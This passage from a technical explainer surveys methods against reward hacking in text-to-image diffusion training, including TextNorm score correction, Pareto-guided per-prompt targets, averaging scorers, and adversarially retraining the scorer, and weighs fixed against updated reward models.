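Kim and colleagues also combined the corrected scores of ImageReward and PickScore. For some kinds of prompt they took the average, and for others they subtracted a penalty that grew with the difference between the two scores. They tested the combined score on 27,500 images that people had labelled as matching or not matching their prompts. The accuracy figure below is the probability that the scorer gives a matching image a higher score than one that doesn't match.

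| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore, corrected with random prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore, corrected with similar prompts | 0.780 |
| Corrected PickScore and ImageReward combined | 0.822 |

The choice of alternative prompts matters, but most of the gain came from adding the second scorer. Each score also takes more computation, since the scorer must process the image with every alternative prompt.

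The team then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the corrected score. With supervised fine-tuning on high-scoring images, the TextNorm model won about twice as many human comparisons of prompt fit as it lost, at similar image quality. With reinforcement learning, the gain in prompt fit was larger, but image quality fell. The team suspects quality fell because its annotators judged mainly prompt fit when labelling the data used to tune the method.

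The formula suggests a more direct cause. If the original score is the sum of prompt fit and general appearance, $r(x,c)=F(x,c)+Q(x)$, then $e^{Q(x)/\tau}$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancels, so the corrected score depends only on prompt fit. Real scorers don't separate the two parts this cleanly, but TextNorm should still remove much of the penalty for blur or noise that leaves the subject recognisable. While it corrects one kind of error, it may make the scorer less sensitive to common degradations.

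Later work also treats disagreement between scorers as a sign that the score may be unreliable. GARDO, for example, applies a KL penalty where scorers disagree but does not change the score itself.

### A separate target for every prompt

Ba and colleagues partly blame reward hacking on the use of a single target for all prompts, so their Pareto-guided method sets a separate target for each prompt. It first generates a set of images for the prompt and applies several scorers to each. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every scorer and higher on at least one. The images that no other image dominates form the Pareto frontier.

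For example, suppose four images have these scores on two scorers.

| Image | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 8 | yes |
| B | 22 | 7 | yes |
| C | 21 | 6 | no, B dominates it |
| D | 19 | 9 | yes |

During training, the method uses optimal transport to pair new, dominated images with points on the frontier so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible. Training then changes the generator to reduce that distance.

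A squared-distance loss pushes the score less as it approaches the target, unlike a loss that subtracts the score from a constant. Once a picture of a plain white cup reaches the best score in its own set, the squared-distance loss stops pushing its score higher.

For weak scorers, the method builds the frontier before training, which ties the target to images that the original generator could already make. GPT-4o checks for early signs of damage. If it finds any, the method drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. The remaining strong scorers then use a frontier that the method updates with new images, so the target can rise again.

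A scorer counts as weak or strong according to how often it predicts human preferences, which ranges from 60.3% for CLIP to 88.5% for HP. The test data include the kind of detailed images that HP learned to rank first, so these figures are a doubtful guide to which scorer is safe to optimise.

After training, 17.1% of images improved on all four of the team's scorers, compared with 8.0% after training on HPS alone. Requiring improvement on all four is a stricter test than an average, because a large gain on one scorer can't offset a loss on another. The test still misses any fault that none of the four scorers detects. The human comparisons described earlier are better evidence that the method works.

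### When averaging scorers helps

Averaging several scorers is simpler than any of these methods, and it works well if the scorers make different mistakes. Suppose $K$ scorers use the same scale, each has an error with variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average's error is

$$v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

Averaging four scorers with uncorrelated errors gives half the typical error of a single scorer. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is 79% of a single scorer's, and adding more scorers can't reduce it below 71%.

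On Xu's blurred faces, whether an average of scorers penalises blur depends on which scorers it includes. If each change is measured against the newer generator's lead, as before, an equal average of PickScore and ImageReward would change by only about +3%, because PickScore's rise and ImageReward's fall nearly cancel. Adding the aesthetic score would bring the change to −20%, a clear penalty. But an average of PickScore and HPSv2 would reward the blur, because both scores rose. These figures come from one set of faces, so they don't establish which scorers to combine in general.

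Scorers with similar training are more likely to make the same mistakes. PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score all build on CLIP, and most preference data come from similar kinds of images. In the GRPO-Guard experiments, for example, the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward rose by 16% when Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on PickScore with ordinary clipping. Yet the sample images had distorted bodies and almost identical faces across random starts. The average couldn't reflect this repetition because each scorer rates one image at a time.

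Combining scorers can also slow training. He et al. tested a reward with 80% of its weight on text accuracy and 10% each on the aesthetic score and ImageReward. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO, which uses the same two scorers only to choose which images to penalise.

### A scorer that learns from the generator's images

All the methods so far keep the scorer's parameters fixed. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead retrains the scorer when the generator seems to be exploiting it. The method borrows from adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to distinguish them from a set of example images. With PickScore as the reward, it works as follows.

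1. Another generator, Qwen-Image, makes eight reference images for each prompt.
2. The generator in training, Stable Diffusion 3, makes 16 images for a prompt. PickScore scores them, and the usual algorithm adjusts the generator.
3. The method compares the average score of the generated images with that of the reference images. While the reference images score higher, PickScore stays as it is.
4. If the generated images score higher, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking. It retrains the last two layers of PickScore's image network to give the reference images high scores and the generated ones low scores.
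5. Generator training continues with the updated scorer.

The loss for the retraining is

$$-\mathbb E_{x_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big]-\mathbb E_{x_{\text{gen}}}\big[\log(1-R(x_{\text{gen}}))\big]$$

where $R$ is the scorer's output. The loss falls as $R$ approaches 1 for reference images and 0 for generated ones.

The earlier example of a faint grid pattern shows why retraining could work. A fixed scorer that adds sharpness, $a$, and grid strength, $b$, keeps rewarding the grid. If the generated images have a grid and the reference images don't, retraining teaches the scorer to lower its score for $b$. But if the generated images are also sharper than the reference images, in a way that people like, the scorer may learn to lower its score for $a$ too.

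Twelve expert evaluators compared images for 100 prompts per reward. They preferred the quality of the method's images to that of Flow-GRPO's 70.0% of the time, although the two generators had almost the same PickScore (22.78 and 22.82). This is good evidence that retraining the scorer reduced the damage to image quality without giving up the gain in PickScore.

PickScore's bias remained. The trained generator won 72.6% of comparisons with the untrained one on aesthetics but tended to do worse on quality, which covers artefacts and distortions. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this.

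They also report a win rate of 85.3% over Flow-GRPO on aesthetics when the reward was text accuracy. A program that reads text isn't suitable for this kind of retraining, so they combined its score with the CLIP similarity between each generated image and a reference image. Both parts of that reward stayed fixed, so the result is not evidence for updating a scorer.

Another scorer, built on DINOv2 to avoid PickScore's bias, keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a small classifier on its features. These features come from the whole image (weighted 70%) and from randomly chosen patches (30%). The patches should make the scorer more responsive to local faults and texture than a single overall feature would. The classifier takes ten training steps for every generator step.

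People preferred the new generator's images to the untrained generator's 72.4% of the time on aesthetics, and also preferred them on quality and prompt fit. The new generator won more than 70% of comparisons on aesthetics and quality against a generator trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the gain probably doesn't come from the reference images alone.

But this scorer measures how much an image resembles the reference images, which is not the same as quality. When the team switched to anime and science-fiction references, the generator moved to those styles. If the reference images from Qwen-Image share a fault, the scorer is not trained to penalise it.

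Retraining the scorer could help with noise and blur if the reference images are clean, since grain would then mark an image as generated. But the method builds on Flow-GRPO and samples in ten steps, which can leave noise in the training images. The scorer might learn to recognise that noise instead of faults in the generator's ordinary output. Scoring images from the ordinary sampler before and after retraining would show whether this happens.

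### Should the scorer stay fixed?

The main advantage of a fixed scorer is that its scores stay comparable. A PickScore of 23 means the same at step 100, at step 1,000 and in another team's experiment. Researchers can test its responses to blur, noise and structural artefacts once, before training, because those responses won't change. Training is also easier to control. When the generator and the scorer both change, a score may fall because the images got worse or because the scorer started scoring lower, and the two networks can keep adjusting to each other without either improving.

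Tests done in advance cannot cover every fault, because training produces images that the scorer has never seen. A fixed scorer gives a new fault the same wrong score however often it appears. GRPO-Guard can slow the generator's movement towards such images, and GARDO can detect them if another scorer gives them a different score, but neither corrects the original scorer's error. Updating the scorer can correct it if the new training data contain the fault and label it correctly.

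The labels are the weak point. The adversarial method labels every reference image good and every generated image bad, which becomes less accurate as the generator improves. FinPercep-RM, the super-resolution scorer that changes in stages, has more precise labels, but they cover only the artefacts of existing models. Asking people to rate new images from the generator during training would address both problems. None of the six methods does this, presumably because of the cost.

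Researchers can train on a scorer that they update during the run and still get comparable scores by tracking progress with a frozen copy of the original. Flow-GRPO allows this because it compares images only within a group, so the scorer must stay the same only while it scores that group. Researchers can also rerun the blur, noise and JPEG tests after every update, which takes no human ratings and would show whether the scorer has lost a response it had at the start.
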